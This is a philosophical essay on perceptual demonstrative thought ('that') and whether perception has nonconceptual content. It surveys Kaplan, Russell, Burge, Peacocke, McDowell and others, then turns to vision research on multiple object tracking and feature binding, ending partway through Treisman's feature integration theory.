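# Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference, and Whether Perception Could Ground Thought in Artificial Systems

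## What it is to think of something as "that"

A perceptual demonstrative is a thought or expression, typically "this" or "that", about an object the thinker currently perceives. These thoughts interest philosophers of mind and language because they seem to be the simplest way of having one particular thing in mind, since seeing the thing seems to be enough. It is harder to explain how seeing could be enough, and vision science has some bearing on that question. The question also extends to machines. A robot with a camera registers the things in front of it, but it is a further question whether anything inside the robot is about those things in the way a person's thought is.

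Suppose a woman walks into a dim kitchen, sees something small and grey on the table, and thinks, "that is moving". Her thought is true if the grey thing is moving and false if it is still, regardless of what else on the table is moving. Yet she has not recognised it. It might be a mouse, a clockwork toy, or a ball of wool in a draught, and if asked what it was, she could do little more than point.

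The content of a thought is what the person thinks, or how the thought represents the world as being. The content of the woman's thought is that a certain thing is moving. A concept is a general way of thinking about things, which a person can use in different thoughts. The woman has the concept of movement, since she can also think of trains and clouds as moving, but she has not settled on a concept for the thing itself, such as "mouse" or "toy". Reference is the relation between a thought, word or internal state and the particular thing it is about.

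A mode of presentation is the way someone thinks of an object. The German logician Gottlob Frege called it "sense" and used it to explain how a true identity statement can tell someone something new. In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1977) describes a speaker who points at Venus in the morning sky and says "that", then points at Venus in the evening and finishes the sentence with "is identical with that". Both gestures pick out the same planet but present it in different ways, so a listener could learn something from the sentence.

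### Reference with and without a description

One way to think about a particular thing is to think of it as whatever fits a description. The heir to an old house may think the oldest cup in it must be valuable. If exactly one cup is the oldest, the thought is about that cup, even if the heir has never seen it and could not say which it is. Sawyer (2012), in *Cognitivism*, contrasts thinking "the tallest man in the bar is handsome", which a person can do without knowing who he is, with seeing the same man and thinking simply "he is handsome". Both thoughts are about the same man, but they come to be about him in different ways.

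Descriptivism is the view that a term or thought refers to whatever fits an associated description. A descriptivist about the kitchen case might propose that the woman's "that" is short for "the thing I am now looking at" or "the object causing this visual experience". Crawford gives the main reasons for doubting this in *Perceptual Demonstrative Thought* (2018). Someone who sees a raccoon in the back yard and thinks "that raccoon is wounded" is thinking about the raccoon, and need not be thinking about herself, the present moment, her own experience or causation. Small children also have such thoughts, though they lack the concepts of perception and causation that these descriptions require. A description of the thing's place ("whatever is just there") seems to require less, but Crawford cites the philosopher Gareth Evans's argument that we can often single out a place only by referring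 to an object there, in which case we cannot be using the place to single out the object.

Mistakes are evidence against the view that richer descriptions determine what a person is thinking about. *Perception, Attention and Demonstrative Thought* (Nogueira de Carvalho, 2020) uses the familiar example of an onlooker who thinks in quick succession "that's a bird", "that's a plane", "that's Superman". At least two of those classifications are wrong, but the onlooker is thinking about the same flying object throughout. So what a person takes a thing to be cannot determine which thing she is thinking about.

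Another argument concerns what might have been. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, calls an expression a rigid designator if it designates the same object in every possible situation. "The President of the U.S. in 1970" is not rigid, because it designates Nixon but would have designated Humphrey if Humphrey had won the election. "Nixon" is rigid, because nobody else could have been Nixon, and Kripke adds in a note that demonstratives can also be rigid. "The oldest cup in the house" would have designated a different cup if somebody had not dropped its predecessor in the sink. If the heir holds a cup and says "that might have been broken", the possibility concerns only the cup in hand.

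In a more elaborate case, Kaplan points at Paul and says, truly, "He now lives in Princeton, New Jersey." Suppose that Paul and another man, Charles, had disguised themselves as each other and swapped places. Kaplan would then have been pointing at Charles, who lives elsewhere. Kaplan holds that what he actually said would still have been true in that situation, so long as Paul still lived in Princeton. If the content of "he" had been "the man who looks like this and is standing there", the truth of what he said would have depended on where Charles lived. Kaplan concludes that the demonstrative contributes only the man himself to the content, a view called direct reference.

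The argument from possible situations shows that a description is not the content of "that", but it leaves open whether a description determines which object the thinker is thinking of. A description can settle what a word refers to without being what the word means. Kaplan marks this difference with Kripke's distinction between fixing a reference and supplying a synonym. The word "I" refers to whoever utters it, but if it also meant "the person who utters this", it would follow that I would not exist if nobody uttered this, which is false. Direct reference also has difficulty with the Venus example, because if both uses of "that" contribute only the planet, it is hard to see why the sentence is informative. Modes of presentation still seem to be needed to explain this, and much of the later debate is over whether a mode of presentation can do so without being a description.

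### Acquaintance and de re thought

The idea that we can think of some objects without using a description goes back to Bertrand Russell. Russell (1912), in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, says that we are acquainted with anything of which we are directly aware, without inference and without relying on knowledge of truths. When he looks at his table, he is acquainted with its colour, shape and hardness as they appear to him, which he calls sense-data. He knows the table itself only as the physical object that causes those sense-data, because he can doubt whether there is a table but cannot doubt the sense-data. He also holds that every proposition we can understand consists wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted. It follows that only Bismarck could make a judgement with Bismarck himself as a constituent; everyone else must use a description such as "the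 first Chancellor of the German Empire". By this standard, the woman in the kitchen is acquainted with a grey appearance and thinks of the thing on the table by description. Geirsson, in *Reclaiming Russellian Singular Thoughts*, points out that Russell was less strict in 1903, when he counted a man called Smith as an object of acquaintance and only Smith's unknown wife as known by description. Many later philosophers have kept Russell's distinction but again allow acquaintance with people and tables.

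Tyler Burge's 1977 paper "Belief De Re" is the most influential of these revisions for the present subject. A de re thought is about a particular object through a relation to it, and not merely through a description that it happens to fit. In Crawford's exposition of the account, a correct report of a de re belief places the believer in an "appropriate nonconceptual, contextual relation" to the object, whereas in a de dicto belief the believer's concepts alone determine what the belief is about. The logical form of the reports reflects this difference. "Ralph believes that someone is wounded" relates Ralph to a complete sentence, which is true or false as it stands. "Ralph believes of that raccoon that it is wounded" relates him to a raccoon and to an incomplete sentence, "y is wounded", which is true or false only of an object. Ralph supplies the object by applying the demonstrative element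 of his thought on that occasion, and in perception he succeeds because the raccoon is acting causally on his eyes. Burge thus replaces Russell's infallible awareness with an act that can refer to ordinary objects but can also fail.

On this account, the object is not part of the thought's content. In *Other Bodies*, Burge (1982) imagines Alfred believing of a sound apple that it is wholesome, then replaces the apple with a rotten one that looks identical. Alfred's belief would be true of the first apple and false of the second, but the nature of his mental state would be the same. Evans and John McDowell hold instead that a different apple would give the thought a different content, and that someone who hallucinates an apple has only the illusion of a demonstrative thought. Crawford defends a position in between, on which thoughts about look-alikes share a content but hallucinations have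 none. On all three positions, a demonstrative thought does not reduce to a descriptive one.

Singular thought is thought about a particular object that does not go through a description. Some philosophers deny that it requires acquaintance with the object, and Sawyer describes two such views. Semantic instrumentalists hold that a person can have singular thoughts about the inventor of the zip just by deciding to call him "Julius". Robin Jeshion thinks this makes singular thought too easy. In Jeshion's theory, a person thinks a singular thought by way of a mental file on an individual, and opens such a file only when the individual matters to her plans, projects or feelings. Americans frightened by an unidentified bomber could therefore have singular thoughts about the Unabomber before anyone knew who he was, and the astronomer Le Verrier could have them about Vulcan, a planet that turned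 out not to exist. Sawyer replies that an acquaintance theory can cover these cases if it allows acquaintance through traces, such as a footprint, and distinguishes thoughts that merely have a singular form from thoughts that succeed in being about something. All sides accept that a person who sees a man in a bar can have singular thoughts about him, so their dispute, which concerns cases without perception, does not affect the example of the woman in the kitchen.

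### The word and the mental act

So far "that" has stood both for a word and for something in a person's mind. They call for different explanations. The word belongs to a public language with rules, and Kaplan describes the rules by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. The content of an expression is what a speaker says by using it on an occasion. Its character is the rule, fixed by linguistic convention, that determines the content on each occasion. He represents both as functions:

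- character: contexts of use → contents
- content: possible circumstances → extensions (an object for a term, a truth value for a sentence)

If two people in different rooms both say "that is moving", their sentences have the same character but different contents, because each person is talking about a different thing. Kaplan's example "I am here now" shows why character and content must be distinguished. The sentence's character ensures that anyone who utters it speaks truly, but its content is not a necessary truth, because the speaker could have been somewhere else.

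The rule that "I" refers to the speaker is enough to fix its reference, whatever the speaker intends. "That" also needs what Kaplan calls a demonstration, typically a pointing gesture, and is incomplete without one. Even with a demonstration, "that" may refer to nothing if the speaker is hallucinating.

Siegel (2002), in *The Role of Perception in Demonstrative Reference*, argues that in the most basic cases a perceptually anchored intention determines what a demonstrative refers to. The speaker perceives an object, intends to refer to it by the word, and has that intention in virtue of perceiving the object. Someone who sees her keys on the table and says "these are mine" meets all three conditions. Someone who stares at her keys without recognising them, points behind her where she believes they are, and says "these are my keys" does not. She perceives her keys and intends to refer to them,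 but her perception plays no part in her intention. Having an object in view is not always enough either. A chameleon may match its background so exactly that a person looking straight at it cannot tell it apart from its surroundings. Siegel holds that even if the person sees the chameleon, seeing it does not make it available for her to refer to as "that".

The usual objection to explaining reference by intentions comes from Marga Reimer. A woman spots her keys on a shared desk, reaches for them, and says "these are mine" as she picks up her colleague's set by mistake. She meant her own keys, but the colleague can rightly answer, "No, those are mine." Reimer concludes that the grabbing fixed the reference. Siegel agrees that "these" refers to the keys in the woman's hand, but explains this by a second intention, anchored by touch, to refer to the keys she is holding. This is a good reply,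 but a speaker who looks at one set while grabbing another would have two perceptually anchored intentions, and something else must then determine which one fixes the reference. Siegel claims the account only for basic cases, and leaves the question of how perceiving a thing anchors an intention to the philosophy of perception.

That unexplained step involves a mental act. The woman in the kitchen says nothing and points at nothing, and no convention of English determines what she is thinking about. In *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*, Raftopoulos and Müller (2006) examine this act, by which they mean the state a person is in when an object draws her attention and she focuses on it. She could put that state into words as "that" but need not. An utterance has a conceptual structure, since whoever makes it must have the concepts its words express. They argue that a person could perform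 the mental act without being able to describe the object, and even without the concept of an object.

### The regress of concepts

So undemanding an act is meant to stop a regress. Suppose the woman's "that" referred to the thing on the table by way of the concepts "grey", "small" and "on the table". We would then have to explain how those concepts came to be about grey things, small things and tables. If the concept of a table refers by way of "furniture" and "flat top", the same question arises for these, and so on until the explanation becomes circular. Raftopoulos and Müller, following Richard Heck and Evans, allow that we understand some concepts through others, but insist that this process must end somewhere, or the whole system of concepts would have no connection with the world. (Computer symbols that people define only by further symbols raise a similar worry.) Adding perceptual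 images does not solve the problem by itself. Nogueira de Carvalho observes that explaining how a thought connects with a picture-like perceptual content only links one mental content to another, and leaves unexplained how the perceptual content connects with the object.

Russell's acquaintance was one way to stop the regress, but it connects thought only to sense-data, not to the table. Burge's contextual relation connects thought to the table itself, but calling the relation nonconceptual does not explain how it works. The regress in this simple form shows only that something other than concepts must connect thought to things. It does not show that perception does this, or that perception could do it while still presenting the object to the thinker in a particular way, as Raftopoulos and Müller believe it can. This leaves open whether perception can stop the regress without drawing on concepts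 and, if it can in a person, whether a machine's perception could do the same.

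## Nonconceptual content and the argument over whether perception has it

Perception can stop the regress of concepts only if it can represent things without drawing on concepts the perceiver already has. A mental state has nonconceptual content if it represents the world in a way that does not require its subject to have the concepts used to specify that content. Suppose a grey thing on the kitchen table looks to a woman to be eighty centimetres away. A theorist needs the concept of a centimetre to say so, but the woman, or a small child beside her, can see the thing at that distance without it. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, restricts the question to content that can be correct or incorrect. The woman's experience is incorrect if the thing is really two metres away, whatever the experience feels like.

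Gareth Evans brought the notion of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) explains it by contrast with belief. Suppose a driver believes that her car is in the driveway. Reporting her belief in the vocabulary of particle physics would be wrong, even if physics correctly describes what makes it true, because she does not think of her car in that way. A report of a belief should use only concepts the believer has. This rule rests on the ideas that a report should be faithful to how a person apprehends the world and that her concepts determine how she apprehends it. Nonconceptualists agree that reports should be faithful, but deny that a perceiver's concepts limit how she can perceive the world. Conceptualists hold that the content of perceptual experience is wholly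 conceptual.

### States and contents

Nonconceptualism can be a claim about what it takes to be in a perceptual state, or a claim about the kind of content the state has. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, calls these the state view and the content view. Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, defines a similar pair:

- A person's mental state has *relatively* nonconceptual content if its content includes something that she does not grasp at the time.
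- A mental state has *absolutely* nonconceptual content if its content is of a different kind from the content of beliefs and thoughts.

Neither claim obviously implies the other. Robert Stalnaker holds that the content of any mental state is the set of possible situations in which the state would be correct. On this theory, seeing that a cup is yellow and believing that it is yellow can have the same content. A person might still need the concept of yellow to believe that the cup is yellow but not to see that it is. The state view would then be right and the content view wrong. Conversely, experience might have a picture-like content that no belief could have, even if the perceiver had every concept needed to describe the picture.

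José Luis Bermúdez doubts that one can hold the state view without the content view. If seeing and believing had the same kind of content, he argues, it would be unclear why only believing requires concepts, whereas a difference in content would explain this. Josefa Toribio argues that a faithful report cannot attribute conceptual content to a creature without concepts, so the state view leads to the content view. These arguments challenge anyone who accepts only the state view, but the two kinds of state could still differ in this way even if the difference is unexplained. In *Yes, We Can*, Eva Schmidt instead proposes defining nonconceptual states by whether a person must *exercise* the relevant concepts to be in them, since someone may possess a concept that plays no part in what she is seeing.

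The argument is difficult partly because philosophers mean different things by "concept". For Speaks, having a concept is just being able to have thoughts that involve it. Peacocke follows Frege and counts two concepts as different if a rational person could accept a thought containing one but not the same thought with the other in its place. By this test "square" and "regular diamond" are different concepts, although they apply to the same shapes. On Heck's more demanding view, having a concept must be a distinct ability that helps explain why a person can think a whole range of thoughts. The claim that perception consists only of concepts is stronger on theories that demand more of concepts.

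### Shades, animals and waterfalls

Evans doubted that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. The argument from fineness of grain develops his doubt:

1. A person looking at two slightly different red chips sees each as having its own particular shade.
2. She has the concept of red, but no concept of either shade.
3. If the content of her experience were wholly conceptual, she could see a chip as having a particular shade only if she had a concept of that shade.
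4. So the content of her experience is not wholly conceptual.

As Heck points out, this argument establishes at most the state view, because premises about which concepts the woman has do not settle whether her experience and beliefs have different kinds of content. An argument from richness, which starts from the amount of detail in a visual scene, has the same limitation. Speaks observes that even if a lifetime of thoughts could not capture everything in a single glance, this would show only that perception contains more information than thought. Heck suspects that Evans was instead thinking of a difference in how perception and thought represent colour. A blue object always looks a completely specific shade of blue, whereas a concept such as "blue" covers many shades. Heck does not think this difference settles the question by itself.

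The argument from animals starts from the idea that a dog and its owner can both see a flat brown surface at a certain distance. Speaks breaks it into three steps: animals have no concepts, so the content of their perception is nonconceptual; human and animal perception have the same kind of content; therefore, the content of human perception is nonconceptual too. Speaks argues that this equivocates between the two meanings of "nonconceptual". If the word means "of a different kind from the content of thought", the dog's lack of concepts does not show that its perception has nonconceptual content. If it means "containing something the subject does not grasp", the conclusion does not follow, because the owner may grasp a content that the dog merely has. Toribio's principle would answer the first objection, since it implies that a creature without concepts cannot have states with conceptual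 content.

The argument also assumes that animals lack concepts and that they see as we do. If being able to tell brown things from others is enough for having the concept of brown, many animals have it. Research on infants faces the same uncertainty about what having a concept requires. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants who had grown used to a screen swinging through 180 degrees took renewed interest when it seemed to pass through an object placed behind it. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke explains such results by crediting infants with an early concept of an object, while others appeal to a representation that needs no concept. John McDowell, the leading conceptualist, rejects the assumption that animals see as we do. He accepts that animals are perceptually sensitive to their surroundings, but not that a dog experiences a surface at a certain distance in exactly the sense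 that a person does. Peacocke finds this hard to believe, partly because the higher animals' sense organs and brain structures are so like ours.

Tim Crane uses the waterfall illusion to argue directly that the content of perception is nonconceptual. A person who stares at a waterfall and then looks at a stationary rock sees the rock as moving, yet also sees it as staying where it is. She has the concepts of movement and rest, so the argument does not depend on her lacking those concepts. Crane reasons that her experience has contradictory content, that conceptual content cannot be contradictory, and therefore that the content of her experience is not conceptual. The second premise is doubtful. Nobody knowingly believes that a rock is both moving and not moving, but anyone can understand the sentence, and a mathematician who derives a contradiction to refute an assumption has to entertain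 one. The experience also may not be strictly contradictory. It may only combine a signal of motion with a signal of unchanged position, which normally come from different scenes.

Heck offers a better argument for the content view by comparing perception with the mental maps people use to find their way. Beliefs combine freely, so someone who can believe that the museum is north of the river can also believe that it is not, or that either the museum or the station is. But no map is the negation of another, and no map represents that one or the other of two maps is right. Correcting a map also differs from correcting a belief. When a traveller finds a café where her map had a bank, she moves one marker, which changes the bank's position relative to many other places at once. Heck concludes that a map's content is a spatial layout and lacks sentence-like structure.

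Visual experience seems to resemble maps in some of these respects. A person who believes that her laptop and her car are both grey can tell just by reflecting that she believes the same thing of each. But if she looks at a ten-by-ten array of blue patches, and the patches in two opposite corners match exactly, she may be unable to say whether they even look the same. This suggests that experience does not apply one reusable concept of the shade to both patches. Heck regards the matter as empirical and offers the example as a reflection on what seeing is like, so it supports a difference in kind between experience and belief but does not prove one. It also casts doubt on attempts to prove, without empirical evidence, that perception must be conceptual.

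### Peacocke's scenario content

Denying that experience has conceptual content leaves open what content it does have. Peacocke gave the most developed answer in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He begins with an origin and a set of axes fixed by the perceiver's body, so that places count as in front of her, to her left and so on. For every point in her visual field that she can discriminate, the theorist then specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. Many ways of filling the space around her will agree with that specification, since they can differ in details too small for her to see or hidden behind what she sees. The content of the experience is the set of all these ways. If S is that set and w is the way the space around her is actually filled, then:

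- the experience is correct if and only if w is a member of S.

Peacocke calls this positioned scenario content. The theorist needs concepts such as saturation to specify S, but the perceiver need not have them. The specification can be as fine as her powers of discrimination, and it can place a surface at a definite distance without giving that distance in inches or centimetres.

It still leaves something out, because a square turned through 45 degrees can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond while S stays the same. To account for this, Peacocke adds a further layer of nonconceptual content that involves objects, properties and relations. Someone who sees the figure as a square sees it as symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides, while someone who sees it as a diamond sees it as symmetrical about the bisectors of its angles. Neither needs the concept of symmetry. Michael Tye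 thinks the difference lies in which properties the experience represents, such as being tilted or being upright, and not in how it represents one property. Arnon Cahen raises another worry, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an account of this kind may describe what experience is like yet fit badly with the role of experience in giving us reasons.

### Experience as a reason for belief

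The strongest case for conceptualism appeals to the way perception gives us reasons for belief. I look at a cup, see that it is yellow, and believe that it is yellow. If someone asks why I believe it, I can say that it looks yellow, which gives a reason for my belief as well as a cause. A blow to the head might also cause that belief, but it would give me no reason for it.

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Wilfrid Sellars argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in a "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. He rejected what he called the Myth of the Given. One form of the myth is that experience supplies particular facts that we can know without knowing anything else, and that everything else we claim to know must ultimately be tested against these facts. McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) applies the criticism to nonconceptual experience. It argues that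 the justifying relations we understand, such as implying something or making it probable, hold only between things that have conceptual content. A nonconceptual impact could at most explain why we have a belief. Since experience does justify beliefs, McDowell concludes that it must already have conceptual content. He thinks we are tempted to suppose that something nonconceptual can justify a belief because we want experience to constrain our thinking from outside.

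On this view, the step from seeing to believing is simple because a person can believe exactly what she sees to be so. Heck notes that the argument bears more on the content view than on the state view, since the state view allows experience and belief to have the same kind of content. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, emphasises that if conceptual content is what makes it possible for experience to support beliefs at all, then the conceptualist must hold that experience is conceptual in every case, and not just that human experience happens to be.

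Peacocke tries to show how a nonconceptual experience could give a reason for a judgement. Suppose a right-angled figure looks symmetrical about the bisectors of its angles. If the perceiver is entitled to take her experience at face value, she can rationally judge "that's a regular diamond", because part of having the concept is being willing to apply it when something looks that way. The judgement is also true if the figure has the shape it appears to have. The perceiver does not infer it from a premise about her experience. Peacocke compares the step from experience to judgement to a valid step in logic, which an ordinary thinker can take rationally without being able to explain why it is valid.

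Bill Brewer objects that a person must be able to recognise her reasons as reasons. He thinks that if her experience is nonconceptual, she could do so only by a roundabout argument: I am in a state of a certain type, states of that type indicate that something is square, so I have reason to think it is square. Peacocke agrees that this would be hopeless, but denies that she needs it. She can ask, "Is its looking *that way* a reason to think it's square?" Here "that way" expresses a concept, but the way of looking it refers to is nonconceptual. Heck, another nonconceptualist, objects that if nonconceptual elements of experience could affect our thinking only when we think about them, the view would come too close to the old theory that we are aware of sense-data. Peacocke can answer that the ordinary judgement "that's a diamond" involves no thought about experience, and that we think about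 ways of looking only when we reflect. In *Introducing Modest Nonconceptualism*, Schmidt relies instead on the fact that an experience and a belief can represent the same state of affairs, even if their contents differ in kind.

These replies weaken the claim that only conceptual content could give a reason, which McDowell's argument depends on. They do not show that human perception works as Peacocke describes, and Brewer has continued to argue that such accounts fail to explain how the subject appreciates her own reasons.

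### "That shade"

Conceptualists still have to deal with fineness of grain. McDowell replies that Evans considered only general concepts, such as those we express by "red" or "lime". Someone who looks at a chip can also think of its colour as "that shade". She then has a demonstrative concept exactly as fine as what she sees, even if she has no name for the colour and has never seen it before. McDowell therefore denies the premise, in the argument above, that she has no concept of either shade.

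One objection is that the phrase "that shade" contains the general concept of a shade, which a child may lack while seeing colours perfectly well. Bermúdez and Cahen (2024), in *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*, record that McDowell responded to this objection in 1998 by changing the phrase to "is coloured thus". Peacocke argues that demonstrative thoughts need no general concept. A listener might think "that's beautiful" of the timbre of a clarinet before having the concept of timbre, and learn only later that it was the timbre she had noticed.

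McDowell and Brewer both say that "coloured thus" expresses a concept, and does not simply gesture at an experience, only if a thinker can still use the concept, however briefly, when the sample is gone. McDowell calls this ability a recognitional capacity, "possibly quite short-lived". In Kelly's formulation, a person possesses a demonstrative concept of something only if they can consistently re-identify it as falling under that concept.

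Kelly then imagines someone who looks at two chips in similar shades of green, side by side. Whenever an examiner asks whether the shades are the same, the subject correctly says no. The examiner then shows one of the chips alone, ten times in a row, and asks each time whether it has the colour that was on the left. The subject says yes five times and no five times. He can evidently see the difference between the shades, but he cannot re-identify this one, so by the conceptualists' own condition he has no demonstrative concept of it. Kelly thinks the case will be familiar to anyone who has dropped two paint samples and then been unable to tell which was the favourite. Diana Raffman's work on colour memory supports the general point that we can discriminate many more shades than we can remember.

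A conceptualist could insist that everyone who sees a shade can remember it for at least a moment. Kelly replies that nothing in the nature of perception guarantees this, and that a contingent fact about human memory cannot support a theory of what experience must be. The conceptualist could also say that the subject sees only that there is *that difference* between the chips, which would require a demonstrative concept of the difference but not of either shade. Kelly is unsure how to answer this, but suspects that someone might also perceive differences they could not re-identify.

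Speaks thinks the case refutes Kelly's condition but does not count against conceptualism. The subject might point at the single chip and say, "I'm not sure whether that colour is the same as the one on the left earlier." He surely understands his own sentence, which he could not do if "that colour" expressed no concept. He also understands the examiner's question, which is about that very colour. Speaks's objection is convincing, and Kelly even concedes that while the subject is looking at the chip he can think many things about its colour, such as that it is darker than one thing and lighter than another. Kelly defends the condition with another imagined case, in which a man shown the same triangle ten times cannot say whether it is the shape he saw before. Kelly claims that this man lacks the concept "that shape", but it is at least as natural to say that he has the concept while he sees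 the triangle and then loses it.

Brewer has since proposed revising the re-identification condition, and Philippe Chuard argues that no version of it is necessary. If they are right, Kelly's case counts against McDowell's 1994 account but not against every form of conceptualism. Conceptualists would then need a new explanation of why a capacity that exists only while the sample is in view counts as conceptual.

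Heck's objection, made in a 2000 paper, would stand however the condition on memory were changed. Seeing a shade is supposed to explain how a person can think of it as "that shade". If the content of her seeing already consists of the concept "that shade", the explanation is circular. Joseph Levine makes the same point when he says that a person has to see a colour before she can demonstrate it, because otherwise she does not know what she is demonstrating. Heck adds the case of someone who seems to see a shade that exists nowhere in nature and that she has never experienced before. There is then no sample for "that shade" to refer to, but her experience still presents a particular colour.

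Brewer answers that the circle arises only if the experience has to cause the concept. On his view, experiencing a colour sample *is* entertaining a content that contains the demonstrative concept, so neither has to come first. Peacocke argues that a child who learns the concept of a pyramid by looking at pyramids cannot need the concept to see them. Speaks gives a reply parallel to Brewer's, that experience could explain how she comes to have the concept even if having the experience is already enough to possess it.

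This answers the simplest form of the circularity charge but creates a problem for demonstrative reference. If seeing the grey thing and thinking of it as "that" are the same act, then seeing cannot explain how "that" gets its object, and something else must connect both to the thing on the table. Peacocke draws a similar lesson for colours and shapes. A perceptual demonstrative is distinguished from others partly by how its referent looks, so we cannot use the demonstrative to explain that way of looking. Bermúdez and Annalisa Coliva have both pointed out a gap in the conceptualist's use of "that shade". Even if people *can* conceptualise every shade they see, it does not follow that they must do so in order to see it.

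### McDowell's revision and the recent debate

In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), McDowell rejects two of his earlier assumptions. One was that an experience has propositional content, the kind a whole sentence expresses. The other was that this content includes everything the experience enables a person to know without inference. Someone who can identify a cardinal and someone who has never heard of cardinals may have experiences that present the bird in the same way, so the concept of a cardinal need not be part of the content of either experience. Experience has what McDowell calls intuitional content, which presents the bird's colour, shape, position and movement as a unity. A thinker can pick out an aspect of this content and put it into words, which gives it discursive content.

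Browning (2019), in *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition*, describes the change as a response to critics, above all Charles Travis. McDowell still calls intuitional content conceptual, because it has the same kind of unity as a judgement and because all of it is available for thought. But the revision brings him much closer to his opponents. Crane remarks that many nonconceptualists could accept that we first take in a scene and then conceptualise parts of it. The two sides still disagree about whether the unity of the scene as we first take it in depends on the capacities we use in judging.

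Work since 2020 has not produced agreement. In 2020 Byrne revived the argument from knowledge. Anyone who believes something has the concepts involved, and knowledge entails belief, so knowledge is a conceptual state too. Byrne uses this link to argue that perception must also be conceptual. This is a change from his earlier *Perception and conceptual content* (2013, first published in 2005), which emphasized how unclear the dispute was. In 2023 Sascha Settegast defended McDowell's appeal to "that shade" by proposing that thought and experience have the same contents but carry them differently, thought in language and experience in its sensory character. If that is right, fineness of grain belongs to the carrier, and we can't infer anything about the content from it.

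Ned Block's *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) uses experiments to argue that perception is by its nature nonconceptual, nonpropositional and iconic, where "iconic" means roughly that it represents as a picture does. One of his main examples is that infants of about six months already perceive hues in categories, but for several more months fail to use a difference in colour to work out that they have seen two objects and not one. Block takes this to show that they perceive colours without yet having colour concepts. This is better evidence than the older appeals to animals, because it compares what the same infants can see with what they can do in reasoning. A critic can still reply that the infants may have colour concepts but fail to use them in this task. The infant studies by themselves also support only the state view; for the content view, Block needs the further claim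 that perception is iconic, much as Heck needed the comparison with maps.

Berger and Rosenthal defend a mixed position in a forthcoming paper. They hold that we perceive colours and shapes through mental qualities alone, which represent in their own way, and that we need both these qualities and concepts to perceive something as a dog or a moving train. On their account, the woman in the kitchen could see a small grey shape without applying any concept, but she would need one to see it as a mouse.

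Evidence that concepts influence perception does not settle whether perceptual content is conceptual. In an experiment by Thorsten Hansen and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people adjusted the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue, and a banana that was actually grey still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas apparently altered what they saw. Fiona Macpherson points out that someone who knew nothing about bananas could still have the same kind of yellowish experience, so its content may be nonconceptual even though concepts helped to cause it. This is a problem for Raftopoulos and Müller, who hold that content is nonconceptual if and only if it comes from visual mechanisms that a person's knowledge and beliefs cannot affect. Their condition may pick out an important class of perceptual states, but it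 is narrower than the usual definition.

Almost all of these arguments are about properties such as shades, shapes and distances. Many chips can share a shade, but the woman's "that" refers to one particular thing. Peacocke's scenario content, for example, would be just as correct if someone had replaced the grey thing with an exact duplicate. For perception to give her thought its object, her visual system must single out the grey thing and keep track of it when it moves, not just register grey at a certain place.

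## How vision picks out and tracks objects before it recognises them

Two red squares of the same size and shade lie side by side on a white table. Any description of how one looks also fits the other, yet anyone can see that there are two. If they are moved around, a viewer can follow the one that began on the left and still know which it is when it ends up on the right. Raftopoulos and Müller, in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, use a pair of squares like these to distinguish object individuation from object identification. Individuating an object means singling it out as one persisting thing, distinct from others. Identifying it means representing it as being of some kind, such as "house", or as fitting some description. Vision has to tell the squares apart by where they are and where they have been, because they differ in no other way.

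People often individuate a thing well before they identify it. Echeverri, in *Object Files, Properties, and Perceptual Content*, describes someone who watches a distant figure approach and eventually recognises an old friend, Pierre. She was following the same moving body before she recognised him, so she cannot have been following it by recognising Pierre. The woman in the kitchen is following the grey thing in the same way but hasn't recognised it yet. Psychologists have tried to find out how vision does this, and how far it depends on attention, knowledge and what things look like.

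### Ten moving crosses

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical white crosses on a screen. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten moved about at random, changing speed and direction every few hundred milliseconds. The students had to keep looking at a small square in the centre, and the experimenters stopped the trial if a student looked away. After at least three seconds, one cross briefly turned into a solid square, and the students had to press a key only if that cross was a target. They missed 9.3% of these changes to targets overall. With five targets, they still caught 85.6%.

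A cross's current appearance didn't show whether it was a target, so the students must have kept track of which cross was which. They might have followed all the targets at once, or moved their attention rapidly between targets, memorising each one's position and assuming when they returned that the nearest cross was the same target. Pylyshyn and Storm designed another experiment to make that serial strategy fail. Eleven students tracked four targets among eight crosses, which moved faster than before, and every target always had another cross close by. The students correctly classified 87.1% of the flashes on targets. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated how well the serial strategy would have done with the same animations. Even at the fastest reported speed of attention, its accuracy would have been below 8% using remembered positions, and below 20% if it also predicted where each target was heading.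 A simulation at a more typical speed, which allowed for lucky recoveries of lost targets, reached 39.8%.

The students might also have tracked only some of the targets and guessed about the rest. If they tracked *t* of the four, their expected accuracy would be:

- (0.979)^*t* × *t*/4 + 0.333 × (4 − *t*)/4

The figure 0.979 is the accuracy for a single target in the earlier experiment, and 0.333 is the chance of guessing correctly among three response keys. The formula gives 49.4% for one target, 64.6% for two and 78.6% for three, all reliably below what the students achieved.

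This is good evidence that people track several objects in parallel. But the students also became slower and less accurate as the number of targets rose. Pylyshyn and Storm suggested that tracking might draw on a limited resource, or that it might be fully parallel but followed by a check of the targets one by one whenever something flashed. They did not decide between these explanations. All the crosses looked alike, so the experiments show that people can track objects without help from features, but not that vision ignores features when they would help. Later discussions sometimes overlook this limit.

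### Features, locations and object files

An object usually has many visible features, and the visual system registers different kinds, such as colour and orientation, separately. When a red square and a green circle are both in view, something must ensure that the red goes with the square. This is the binding problem, and the psychologist Anne Treisman's feature integration theory was an influential answer to it. According to Treisman and Gelade (1980), perception proceeds roughly as follows:

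1. The visual system registers simple features across the whole scene at once, with a separate map for each kind of feature.
2. Attention selects one location.
3. The visual system combines the features that the maps record at that location and assigns them to one object.
4. Attention moves to another location, and the process repeats.

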